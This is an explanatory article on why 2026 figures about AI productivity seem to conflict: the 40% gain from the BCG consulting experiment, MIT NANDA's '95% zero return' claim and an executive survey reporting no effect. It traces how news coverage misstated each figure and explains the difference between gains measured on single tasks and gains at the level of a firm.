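# AI productivity gains in controlled experiments and in firm-level surveys in 2026

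## The February 2026 survey story and the figures it compared

Productivity is the amount of output that a person, business or economy gets from labour and other resources. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists have tried to find out whether generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, raises productivity. Some have run controlled experiments, in which one group does a task with AI and another does it without. Others have asked companies what has changed since they adopted the technology. By early 2026, the experiments and the company surveys seemed to contradict each other.

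The story relied mainly on three figures. In a 2023 experiment with management consultants, AI improved performance on some tasks by nearly 40%. In 2025 a project at the MIT Media Lab reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. In February 2026 *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

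The three figures could all be accurate because they measure different things. The 40% describes how well individuals did a set exercise, the 95% concerns the finances of company AI projects, and the nine in ten is a count of managers' opinions about sales per employee. The differences between them don't show that the experiments were wrong or that companies were wasting a large gain.

### How the coverage put the figures together

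The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US organisation that circulates economists' working papers, issued the paper by Yotzov and colleagues on 16 February 2026. Several outlets called it an NBER survey, although three central banks and an Australian university had collected the answers. Fortune magazine covered it the next day in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rogelberg began with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics, known as the Solow paradox, and presented the survey as a repeat of it. He later contrasted the survey with the experiment, writing that MIT researchers had claimed in 2023 that AI could lift a worker's performance by nearly 40%, but that newer data were "failing to show these promised productivity gains".

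Fortune reissued the story on 19 April. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) added some newer studies and kept the comparison with the 40% figure. Neither version includes the 95% figure.

Rogelberg's sentence in Fortune about the 40% gain follows, almost word for word, one by Somers in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, but it leaves out a condition. Somers wrote that the gain applied when people used AI "within the boundary of its capabilities", and that performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points when they used it outside that boundary. Outlets also differ in whom they credit for the experiment. Fast Company Middle East attributed it to Harvard Business School.

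Other outlets added the 95% figure, and each described it differently. ITPro reported in *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* that "95% of AI pilots failed to deliver productivity gains". Landymore credited Fortune for the survey story in Futurism's *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning* and wrote that 95% of companies that had incorporated AI saw "no meaningful growth in revenue". NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment* used the phrase "zero return on the investment". By July, 高 (2026) was presenting the figure as a reported failure rate for corporate AI projects in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

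A single project can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. If a law firm's staff draft contracts faster with AI, drafting has become more productive. But if the firm charges by the contract and wins no new clients, its revenue does not grow. Whether it earns a return depends on what it paid for the software and whether faster drafting let it cut other costs. The project would pass ITPro's test but fail Futurism's.

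Some of the confusion began with the MIT project's own text. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) opens by stating that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Another sentence in the report states that 5% of integrated pilots (small-scale trials) were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L impact" (profit and loss). Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted this second sentence when the report came out. The unit changes from organisations to pilots, and the result changes from zero return to no measurable impact, which is not necessarily zero. Neither sentence mentions revenue growth or productivity. NDTV stayed closest to the opening claim.

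The survey's headline figure also varied. The abstract of the February version said "over 80%" of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity, while the body gave 89% for productivity and more than 90% for employment. In March, Yotzov and colleagues changed the abstract to nine in ten. The figures are compatible if "over 80%" counts firms that saw neither effect. If roughly 90% reported no effect on employment and 89% reported none on productivity, then between 79% and 89% reported no effect on either. News reports used different figures too. The Register's "more than 80%" also appeared in The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?*, and Fortune gave nearly 90%. NDTV applied "over 90 per cent" to both questions, then gave the correct 89% for productivity further down. TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?* gave 89% and 90% for the separate questions and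 did not mention the experiment or the MIT report.

Some of the errors could change what a reader concludes. Tom's Hardware's *Over 80% of companies report no productivity gains from AI so far* applied the 80% to businesses that used AI, but the researchers had counted all firms, 31% of which used none. (If no firm without AI reported an effect, then about 84% of the firms with AI reported none either, so the claim may still be true.) Tom's Hardware also wrote that a third of the executives used AI themselves, but the paper's figure is more than two thirds. Landymore wrote that the question concerned AI's impact generally and not only its use in the workplace, but Yotzov and colleagues asked how the adoption of AI had affected the volume of sales per employee "in your business".

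The story continued to circulate through the year. In August, Fortune repeated the nine-in-ten figure in the headline *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). In October, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whom Rogelberg had quoted in February, wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) and Moore's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (2026) both reported his statement. Financial payoff is yet another measure, and it differs from productivity because a firm can produce more per employee without earning more if competition forces its prices down.

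The table sets out what lies behind each of the three figures.

| Headline figure | People or organisations studied | Measure | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 40% better performance (2023 consulting experiment) | Nearly 800 consultants at Boston Consulting Group | Performance on set consulting tasks within AI's abilities | One session of work | Consultants doing the same tasks without AI |
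| 95% with no return (MIT NANDA) | Organisations, through more than 300 public AI deployments, 52 interviews and a survey of 153 senior leaders | Return on generative AI, or measurable effect on profit and loss | Deployments up to mid-2025 | No comparison group |
| 89% with no effect on productivity (Yotzov and colleagues) | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, at firms with and without AI | Executives' judgement of AI's effect on the volume of sales per employee | The three years before the survey of November 2025 to January 2026 | No comparison group |

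### Task, worker, firm and economy

Researchers measure the effect of AI on productivity at four levels, and a percentage at one level does not carry over to the next.

A task-level gain is the change in speed, quantity or quality when a person does one defined piece of work with AI instead of without it. The 40% figure is a task-level gain, although Fortune described it as a gain in a worker's performance. A worker's productivity covers everything the person does in a week or a month, including meetings, phone calls and checking, which AI may not help with. Firm-level productivity is what a whole business produces per employee or per hour, so the work of people who never use AI counts as much as the work of those who do.

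Suppose that a lawyer in the imaginary law firm spends four hours of a 40-hour week drafting contracts and that AI cuts the drafting time by 40%. That saves 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. If one employee in ten does this kind of work, and every hour saved goes into something equally valuable, output per employee across the firm rises by about 0.4%. With these invented numbers, a large gain on one task becomes a very small gain for the firm, even under the generous assumption that no saved time is wasted. The same calculation cannot be done for the consulting result, because that result is a gain in performance on an exercise, not a saving of time.

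An executive at such a firm could easily answer "no impact". The survey offered five answers: no impact, and positive or negative effects of either less or more than 5%. To choose the strictly correct one, the executive would have to notice a change of less than 0.5% over three years. The average effect in the survey was about that size. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, puts the reported boost at 0.29%. The match with the invented firm is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it makes finding 40% and "no impact" in the same news story somewhat less surprising.

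Statisticians mostly use two measures of productivity for a whole economy. Labour productivity is output divided by labour input, in hours or in employees. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, so it leaves out growth that comes from buying more machines. Gains at individual firms do not simply add up to a gain for the economy. If a law firm uses AI to work faster and takes clients from a rival as a result, its sales per employee rise and the rival's fall.

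Yotzov and colleagues cited several studies that found large gains on particular tasks, including the consulting experiment, but called the economy-wide gains "less certain". As evidence they gave three forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.66% to US total factor productivity over ten years, while Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expect it to add 1.5 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for a decade. The third forecast is that AI will raise total factor productivity in Europe by around 1.1% over five years. ITPro merged the two US forecasts into a total factor productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points over a decade. The Goldman Sachs forecast compounds to about 16% over ten years, so ITPro understated it roughly tenfold.

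Mein-MMO's *Thousands of CEOs have just admitted that AI has no impact* more openly mixed forecasts for firms with results from individual tasks. Executives had forecast that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, and the article called this "far from the 40%" that it said researchers had predicted in 2023. Those researchers had measured how consultants performed on an exercise and had made no predictions about firms.

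### What an experiment can show and what a survey can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets AI. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in skill, experience and motivation, so if the group with AI does clearly better, AI is the likely cause. No other method in this field gives such strong evidence that AI made the difference. However, the result holds only for the tasks, people and software in the experiment. Researchers usually study a task they have chosen, without the clients, approvals and interruptions that surround the same work in an office. But an economist at MIT's business school told Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, that the effect of AI on productivity is hard to measure in an ordinary workplace. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by assigning AI by chance to entire businesses, but such experiments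 are harder to arrange.

A finance director answering an executive survey can see the whole business, including the departments where AI changed nothing and the projects that failed, which an exercise leaves out. A well-drawn sample of directors can also represent a country's firms. But the survey has no comparison group. To say what AI did to sales per employee, an executive has to compare the firm with how it would have been without AI, which nobody has observed. Sales per employee also change with demand and hiring. The Week quoted reporting by the radio programme Marketplace that new investment in research and a loosening labour market were raising business productivity at the same time, which makes any contribution from AI hard to pick out.

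Two surveys may also measure different things. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that some datasets record the invention of AI and others its use, and that some record what firms do and others what investors believe about those firms. Studies can therefore reach different conclusions without any being wrong.

Executives may overlook a small gain, as in the law firm, or credit AI with an improvement that had another cause. There is some evidence that they overstate gains. In a separate survey of US executives, Sparks, Meyer and colleagues found that respondents reported positive effects on productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. If executives generally overstate gains, it is less likely that the nine in ten failed to notice a large one.

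## The 2023 consulting experiment behind the 40% figure

The figure of nearly 40% comes from an experiment with staff of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in the spring of 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported that consultants who used GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, scored 38% higher on a set of business exercises than consultants without AI. Those who were also given brief training in using it scored 42.5% higher. Somers cited both percentages in the article for MIT's business school and summarized them as "nearly 40%". Rogelberg named no study in Fortune, but the wording is so close to Somers's that there is little doubt the figure came from that article.

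Only one of the study's nine authors, Katherine Kellogg, worked at MIT, although Fortune credited the study to "MIT researchers". Three worked at Harvard Business School, three at BCG, and one each at the Wharton School and Warwick Business School. BCG collected the data and passed them to the researchers, and one of the Harvard authors advised BCG on AI strategy. However, the team had registered its design and main analyses in advance, which limits how far anyone could pick out flattering results afterwards.

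### How the experiment worked

The 758 consultants who finished the experiment made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. Each spent up to five hours on it, and their effort and results could affect their bonuses. Everyone began with an exercise without AI, which the researchers used to measure each person's skill. The researchers then assigned the consultants randomly to three groups. The control group worked without AI, another group could use GPT-4 through a chat platform, and the third had the same platform plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

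Each consultant did one of two exercises. In the first, 385 people developed a new shoe for a fictional company. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, such as listing ten shoe ideas for a neglected sport, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 people analysed a business case that had a right answer. The researchers tested both exercises beforehand. They chose shoe tasks that GPT-4 could do well from simple instructions, and adjusted the business case until GPT-4 got it wrong. They used the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks GPT-4 could and couldn't do well. They called it jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

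In March 2026, the journal *Organization Science* published a revised version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, with new grades for the shoe exercise. The table gives the averages from that version.

| Measure | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe exercise: grade, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe exercise: share of questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
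| Shoe exercise: time taken to reach the last question | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Business case: share of consultants with the right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Business case: grade for a coherent argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

### Quantity, speed and quality

AI raised the quantity of work on the shoe exercise by about 12%. Consultants without AI answered just under 15 of the 18 questions on average, and those with AI answered between 16 and 17. The result is weak evidence of how much more a consultant could produce in a week, because the exercise had only 18 questions. Even if everyone with AI had answered them all, the increase would have been only 21%.

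The gain in speed was larger. Consultants with AI took about 25% less time to reach the last question. At that pace, a consultant could do a third more work in an hour, but the experiment gave them no extra tasks to do in the time they saved. All of them had to stay on the exercise for the full 90 minutes, and the last question, an outline for a 2,500-word article, was meant to fill the remaining time.

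The 40% figure describes an increase in the quality of the consultants' answers, not in the amount of work they produced. In the 2023 version, two people graded each answer. The control group averaged 4.1, and access to GPT-4 added 1.56 points, or 38% of that average. A consultant whose launch plan scores 5.7 instead of 4.1 has still written one plan. The firm's sales go up only if the client pays more for the better plan or comes back for another, and a grade cannot predict either.

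The percentage also depends on the scale. If the graders had marked the same answers from 0 to 9 instead of from 1 to 10, every score would have been a point lower and the same gain would have been 50%. The choice of grader mattered too. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 also graded the answers, and its marks showed smaller gains, 17% without the training and 19% with it, partly because it gave the control group higher marks. For the 2026 version, three business students graded each answer, and the gains were 30% and 34%. Marks from design students with footwear experience showed gains of 36% and 39% for the whole exercise, but only 12% and 14% when the students judged only the creativity of single shoe ideas.

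Every set of graders preferred the work done with AI, so there is little doubt that it was better. The size of the improvement is far less certain, and the researchers' own average is now 32%.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who had the training pasted more of GPT-4's text into their answers, and that those who pasted more tended to get higher grades. The grade therefore partly measured how well GPT-4 writes. The shoe ideas from consultants with AI were also more alike than those from consultants without it. Graders who mark one answer at a time would not penalise that similarity, but it might matter to a client who asks several consultants for ideas.

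### Weaker and stronger consultants

News reports often add that AI helped weaker consultants most. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first exercise improved by 43% with AI, and those in the top half by 17%. Both groups were highly skilled by most standards, since BCG hires about 1% of its applicants.

These two percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, not with the control group, so they cannot be compared with the 38%. They probably also exaggerate the difference between the two halves. Some people scored in the bottom half because they had a bad half hour, and they would do better the next time with or without AI. Some in the top half were lucky and would do worse the next time without AI. Comparing people with their first scores counts both changes as effects of AI. An experiment on writing, described below, provides better evidence that AI narrows gaps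 between workers, because the researchers could see how far the gap narrowed without AI.

### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

In the business case, consultants had to identify which of a company's three brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84% found the right brand, compared with about 65% of those with AI, a difference of 19 percentage points.

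The training seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups is statistically weak. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author, told Somers that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The consultants with AI also finished faster, and graders who did not know the right answer found their arguments more coherent, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who looked only at speed and how well the memos read would have concluded that AI was a success on this task too.

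Most professional jobs contain both kinds of task, and workers cannot always tell which is which. In the business case, AI saved about nine minutes per person. A firm that wanted to catch the additional mistakes would have to check every recommendation, and nine minutes of checking per case would cancel the saving. If nobody checks, the firm keeps the saving but gives wrong advice about 35% of the time instead of 16%. Whether the gains on work like the shoe exercise outweigh these mistakes depends on how often each kind of task comes up and how much harm a mistake does, neither of which the experiment measured. It included only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities, which the 2026 version lists as a limitation.

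### The other 40% of 2023

A different experiment from the same year also produced a 40% figure, and both its authors were at MIT. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. They took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the control group, a decrease the authors put at 40%. Grades were 18% higher with ChatGPT.

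The two 40% figures are easy to confuse. A reader who searches for MIT researchers and a 40% gain in 2023 will find Noy and Zhang, while VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds* is about the consultants. The consultants' 40% is an increase in grades, which can't be converted into an increase in output. Noy and Zhang's 40% is a saving of time, which is much more directly connected to output. Someone who needs 17 minutes for a text that used to take 27 can write nearly 60% more texts in a day, if there is demand for them.

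Noy and Zhang also had a better test of whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. People in their control group who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with only 0.14 in the group with ChatGPT. Since the control group shows how much scores change between tasks without ChatGPT, most of the narrowing must come from ChatGPT.

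Part of the reason is that the participants wrote very little themselves. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. About half said they had edited it, but most of them spent no more than two minutes on it after pasting in the text. The editing did not help, as participants who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than its unedited answers did.

This worked because the tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose and needed no knowledge of a particular company or customer, and the graders did not check facts. Noy and Zhang acknowledged this and expected the direct gains in the real economy to be "somewhat lower". Noy explained in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that people at work also have to check the facts and write the instructions. Two weeks after the experiment, participants who had used ChatGPT in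 their own jobs rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among users in the experiment. About a third of those not using it at work said it was no use for their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers.

### Gains in daily work

Studying people in their normal work avoids some of these problems. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as a large software company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

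Of the figures in this section, the 15% is the closest to what economists mean by productivity, because it measures issues resolved per hour across all of an agent's chats. The gain came from agents spending less time on each chat, handling more chats at once and resolving a slightly larger share of them. But the evidence that AI caused the gain is somewhat weaker than in the two experiments, because the company gave agents the assistant in stages rather than at random.

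The gains also varied widely between agents. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour, while the best agents became slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that agents had learned from the assistant, since they stayed more productive than before even when it broke down.

The 40% figure measures a gain in grades and the 15% figure measures a gain in the rate of work. The jobs and the software also differ, so the two figures don't show that a 40% gain shrinks to 15% in a real workplace. They show only that a well-measured gain in daily work can be large and still fall well below the headline figure.

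A newer trial found much smaller gains. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about six seconds out of roughly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

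One reason for the small effect is that agents used the suggestions in only about 22% of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that an agent who used them in every chat would have shortened chats by 4.2%, which is still far from 15%. The two numbers measure different things, though, because agents can also get through more issues per hour by handling more chats at once. A more important reason may be the work itself. The assistant helped at the start of the chat, which took about half a minute. Much of the remaining time went on tasks the assistant didn't speed up, such as getting the seller to approve a refund. Economists call a step like this a bottleneck, because it limits the speed of the whole process. Alibaba's rules on what an agent could offer a customer also stayed the same, which would explain why the assistant resolved no more problems.

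Access to the assistant lowered the ratings of the agents who had been rated highest before the trial, and led more of their customers to contact support again. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routine of moving between several chats, though the evidence is only suggestive. They doubt that the agents trusted it too much, because this group used it least.

Wider reviews of the experiments also report large differences between tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found substantial gains on simple tasks but very mixed results overall. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) says the effect can also vary by industry and a person's role.

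All of these results are now partly out of date, because models have improved enormously since. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, Noy and Zhang's participants used an even older model, and Alibaba's assistant dates from 2023 although the paper is from 2026. The 2026 version notes that a new model can bring a task within AI's abilities, so the brand case may no longer be difficult, and the 19-point fall is not a current error rate. The gains on suitable tasks may well be larger today. Better models do not remove every limit, since an Alibaba agent with a perfect diagnosis after one second would still have to wait for the seller.

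### What the experiment could not show about a firm

The shoe company was fictional, so the experiment had no customers who might have wanted more plans or better ones. Whether faster work raises sales per employee, the measure in the executive survey, depends on demand. Even on real BCG projects, the two are only loosely connected. A senior manager there told the researchers that once a consultant delivers work on time, the number of days or hours spent on it does not affect the consultant's evaluation. A consultant who finishes in a quarter less time therefore may not produce a gain that the firm would record.

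The consultants also worked alone. An executive at a large footwear company found that the shoe exercise matched the company's own process almost exactly, except that it left out the step of working out how the new shoe would fit in with existing products. In a real company, that step would probably involve other departments with their own plans and timetables, and the wait for their answers can stay the same even when AI speeds up the drafting.

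The experiment also left out the time needed to check the work. Each task ended when the consultant submitted an answer, and the graders' hours were not counted. In a consultancy, a manager reads the memo before the client does. If AI makes junior staff faster but their mistakes more persuasive, some of the time they save becomes extra work for the manager, yet the experiment would still count all of it as a gain.

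The study's main limitation is its choice of tasks. The researchers picked 18 questions because GPT-4 could handle them and one case because it could not. This was a sensible way to show that both kinds of task exist, but the sizes of the gain and the loss depend on the selection. Estimating the effect on a consultant's whole job would require knowing how much of the working week resembles the shoe exercise, how much resembles the brand case, and how much resembles neither.

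## The 2025 MIT report behind the 95% figure

The 95% figure comes from a 26-page report, *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, which MIT NANDA issued in July 2025. NANDA develops shared technical rules that let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) work with one another. The report contains no calculation showing "zero return" for 95% of organisations. Its closest result concerns only custom AI tools, which about 5% of organisations had successfully put to use. Most of the other 95% had never tried one out.

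### How the team collected its evidence

Between January and June 2025, the four authors reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had disclosed publicly, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They called their findings preliminary. The only reviewer they named, Pradyumna Chari, was also an author.

Kevin Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, objected that the MIT report gave no information about who these organisations and leaders were. The report did acknowledge that companies willing to discuss their difficulties with AI might differ from those that refused. Aditya Challapally, the lead author, told Estrada (2025), in the Fortune article *MIT report*, that companies were often hesitant to share their failure rates, which is a serious problem because the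 report's best-known finding is a failure rate.

The report's appendix lists interview questions that could have produced a proper estimate, but the report does not give the answers to any of them. One question asked how many AI pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024, and the next asked how many of those were now deployed at scale. Another asked whether the organisation had observed a measurable return from any deployment of generative AI. If 49 or 50 of the 52 organisations had answered no to that question, there would have been some basis for the headline figure.

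### From "zero return" to custom tools

The report's summary opens with a claim of zero return, then covers AI systems built for particular business tasks, whether custom-made or bought from a vendor. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated such a system, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had reached production, meaning regular use.

A chart three pages later repeats these percentages but labels the last step "successfully implemented". A note under it defines success as a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" that users or executives had remarked on. The next paragraph refers to "the 95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". The report never explains how the opening sentence follows from this chart, but the 95% almost certainly comes from the chart.

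The success rate depends on which organisations count as having had a chance to succeed. The table applies the chart's percentages to 100 organisations.

| Organisations included | Number | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Those that considered a custom tool | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Those that piloted one | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Of the 95 organisations without a success, 40 had never considered a custom tool, another 40 had considered one but not piloted it, and 15 had run a pilot that did not lead to a success. The 95% in news reports of failed pilots therefore included 80 organisations that had not run a pilot.

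This reading assumes that every percentage in the chart is a share of all organisations. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the authors did not make this clear. If each percentage were instead a share of the step before, successful organisations would make up only 0.6% of the total, or less than one of the 52 interviewed. The wording of the summary also fits the reading that the percentages are shares of all organisations.

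In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), Rob Wiblin used the same percentages to argue that the real success rate was 25%. That is a fairer figure for organisations that tried a custom tool, but it isn't a success rate for pilots either, because one organisation can run many. If each of the 20 organisations ran ten pilots, and five organisations had one success each, only 5 of the 200 pilots, or 2.5%, would have succeeded. The failure rate for pilots could therefore be even higher than 95%, but there is no way to tell without the answers about the number of pilots.

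The sample was also small. The chart is based on individual interviews, and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. If three organisations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The NANDA sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The report describes the chart's figures as only "directionally accurate", which Werbach found impossible to reconcile with a flat statement that 95% got nothing.

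### What counted as success

Werbach also pointed out that a project the chart counts as unsuccessful may still have had some return. A tool that saves a department a few hours a week has some value but probably no "marked" effect. The summary uses a looser test, whether the tool reached production, so a tool that staff use every day to modest effect would count as a success there but not in the chart. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators.

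Wiblin called the bar for success "insanely high". Its wording was strict, but the evidence it required was weak, since a user or an executive only had to remark on the effect, without producing financial accounts. The chart may therefore have missed useful tools and counted some that people merely liked.

*The GenAI Divide* also says it measured returns only six months after a pilot. Its research ended in June 2025, so a pilot that finished after December 2024 could not have completed those six months. Large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, according to the report, so some of the projects in the 95% may have been unfinished. The report acknowledges that six months might be too short for complex systems and might understate success.

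### Chatbots and employees' own accounts

The 5% excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were the most common way of using generative AI at work. According to the same chart, 80% of organisations had investigated these tools, 50% had piloted them and 40% had implemented them.

The MIT report gives a success rate of about 83% for chatbots, which is roughly the 40% of organisations where they succeeded divided by the 50% that ran a pilot. The chatbot rate therefore covers only organisations that ran a pilot, while the 5% rate for custom tools covers every organisation. Chatbots succeeded at 83% of organisations that ran a pilot and 40% of all organisations, compared with 25% and 5% for custom tools. Custom tools did much worse either way, but comparing 83% with 5% makes the gap look far larger than it was.

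The authors dismissed the chatbots because they "primarily enhance individual productivity, not P&L performance". They did not measure individual productivity, but their remark contradicts news reports that the project found no productivity gains. Wiblin argued that if each employee gets more done, profits should rise, at least in a well-managed company. Profits can rise this way only if the company sells more or spends less as a result.

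Only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed reported regularly using personal AI tools for work. One chart gives this as 90% of employees, which is a different claim, since a company counts if it has just one regular user. *The GenAI Divide* also states that this private use, which it calls "shadow AI", often delivered a better return than official projects. If that is true at close to 90% of companies, 95% of organisations cannot be getting zero return.

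Such gains are hard to find in a company's accounts. A head of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company asked the interviewers how to quantify the effect of a tool that made the team faster but would not "directly move revenue or decrease measurable costs". A chief operating officer at a manufacturer said that the company was processing some contracts faster but nothing fundamental had changed. Both could truthfully have reported no measurable effect on profit even though their staff were saving time.

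### Why the pilots stalled

Executives and users at the 52 organisations rated how often they met various obstacles to using AI more widely. They rated unwillingness to adopt new tools highest, followed by concerns about the quality of the AI's output. Other obstacles included poor design, weak support from senior management and the difficulty of changing how people work. The ratings measure how common people thought each obstacle was, not how many projects it stopped.

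*The GenAI Divide* concluded from its interviews that the main problem was a "learning gap", because most tools did not remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked. Its best example was a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool. She preferred to draft with ChatGPT because she could keep revising the result until it was right, but she didn't trust it with high-stakes contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

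This is a believable account of the AI tools of early 2025, and it fits the Alibaba trial, in which an assistant sped up one step and left the rest of the process unchanged. But the report plays down its own finding that users ranked output quality as the second most common obstacle, and says that the quality of the models did not seem to explain the failures.

The report's advice to buy tools rather than build them has an even weaker basis. It states that about 67% of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of those built in-house. A table then presents almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different measure. Partners could have supplied two thirds of the tools in use without two thirds of partnerships succeeding. And if a third of in-house tools did reach deployment, the report's statement that only 5% of custom tools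 reach production must be wrong. Fortune reported the 67% as a success rate without mentioning the conflict.

The report is more useful on where profits did appear. The most successful organisations saved between $2 million and $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. Others cut their spending on creative agencies by 30%. According to the report, these gains came without large cuts in staff. Cancelling a contract lowers costs immediately and by a known amount, unlike saving an hour of a salaried employee's time. The figures come from selected successes at unnamed organisations, so they cannot show how common such savings were.

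### How the figure spread and what critics said

Estrada's article appeared on 18 August 2025 with a headline stating that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. She wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". The NANDA report does not use that measure, and her use of it may explain why some later coverage described the 95% as a lack of revenue growth. She also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, more than twice its real size. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, repeated those numbers in Fortune three days later.

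The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 1.4% on 19 August (Fortune, 2025). *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) linked the sell-off to both the report and a warning about an AI bubble from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Few people could check the claim at first. Werbach, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, requested the report through a form on NANDA's website and received nothing. He eventually found a copy attached to someone else's LinkedIn post. After reading it several times, he still could not work out where the 95% came from, and he called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. He did not suspect bad faith, and guessed that the authors had done their best without fully appreciating academic standards. He also warned that a failure to prove that most AI projects fail does not show that they succeed.

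Other critics focused on what the authors stood to gain. The report recommends agents that remember and learn, and it names NANDA's own protocol as part of the infrastructure these agents will need. It also warns companies that they are running out of time to choose. Raynovich wondered whether the report was stealth marketing. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on AI agents, and the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. The report does acknowledge NANDA's involvement.

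Kahn agreed that NANDA might have had an incentive to find that existing AI was failing, but saw no sign that it had skewed the results. That seems fair, though outsiders could hardly detect skewed results without the data. The conflict of interest casts most doubt on the proposed remedy. The interviews give reasons to want software that remembers corrections, but the report includes no test showing that NANDA's protocol would make a project more profitable.

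Ramesh Raskar and Chari, the two authors based at MIT, did not answer written questions about their method in late 2025. Tod Machover, the faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, described the report as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. MIT's media relations office confirmed that MIT researchers had been involved, but called the report unpublished work. In September 2026, Zava (2026) wrote in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* that people were still citing the 95% figure in budget meetings and that it was still impossible to reconstruct.

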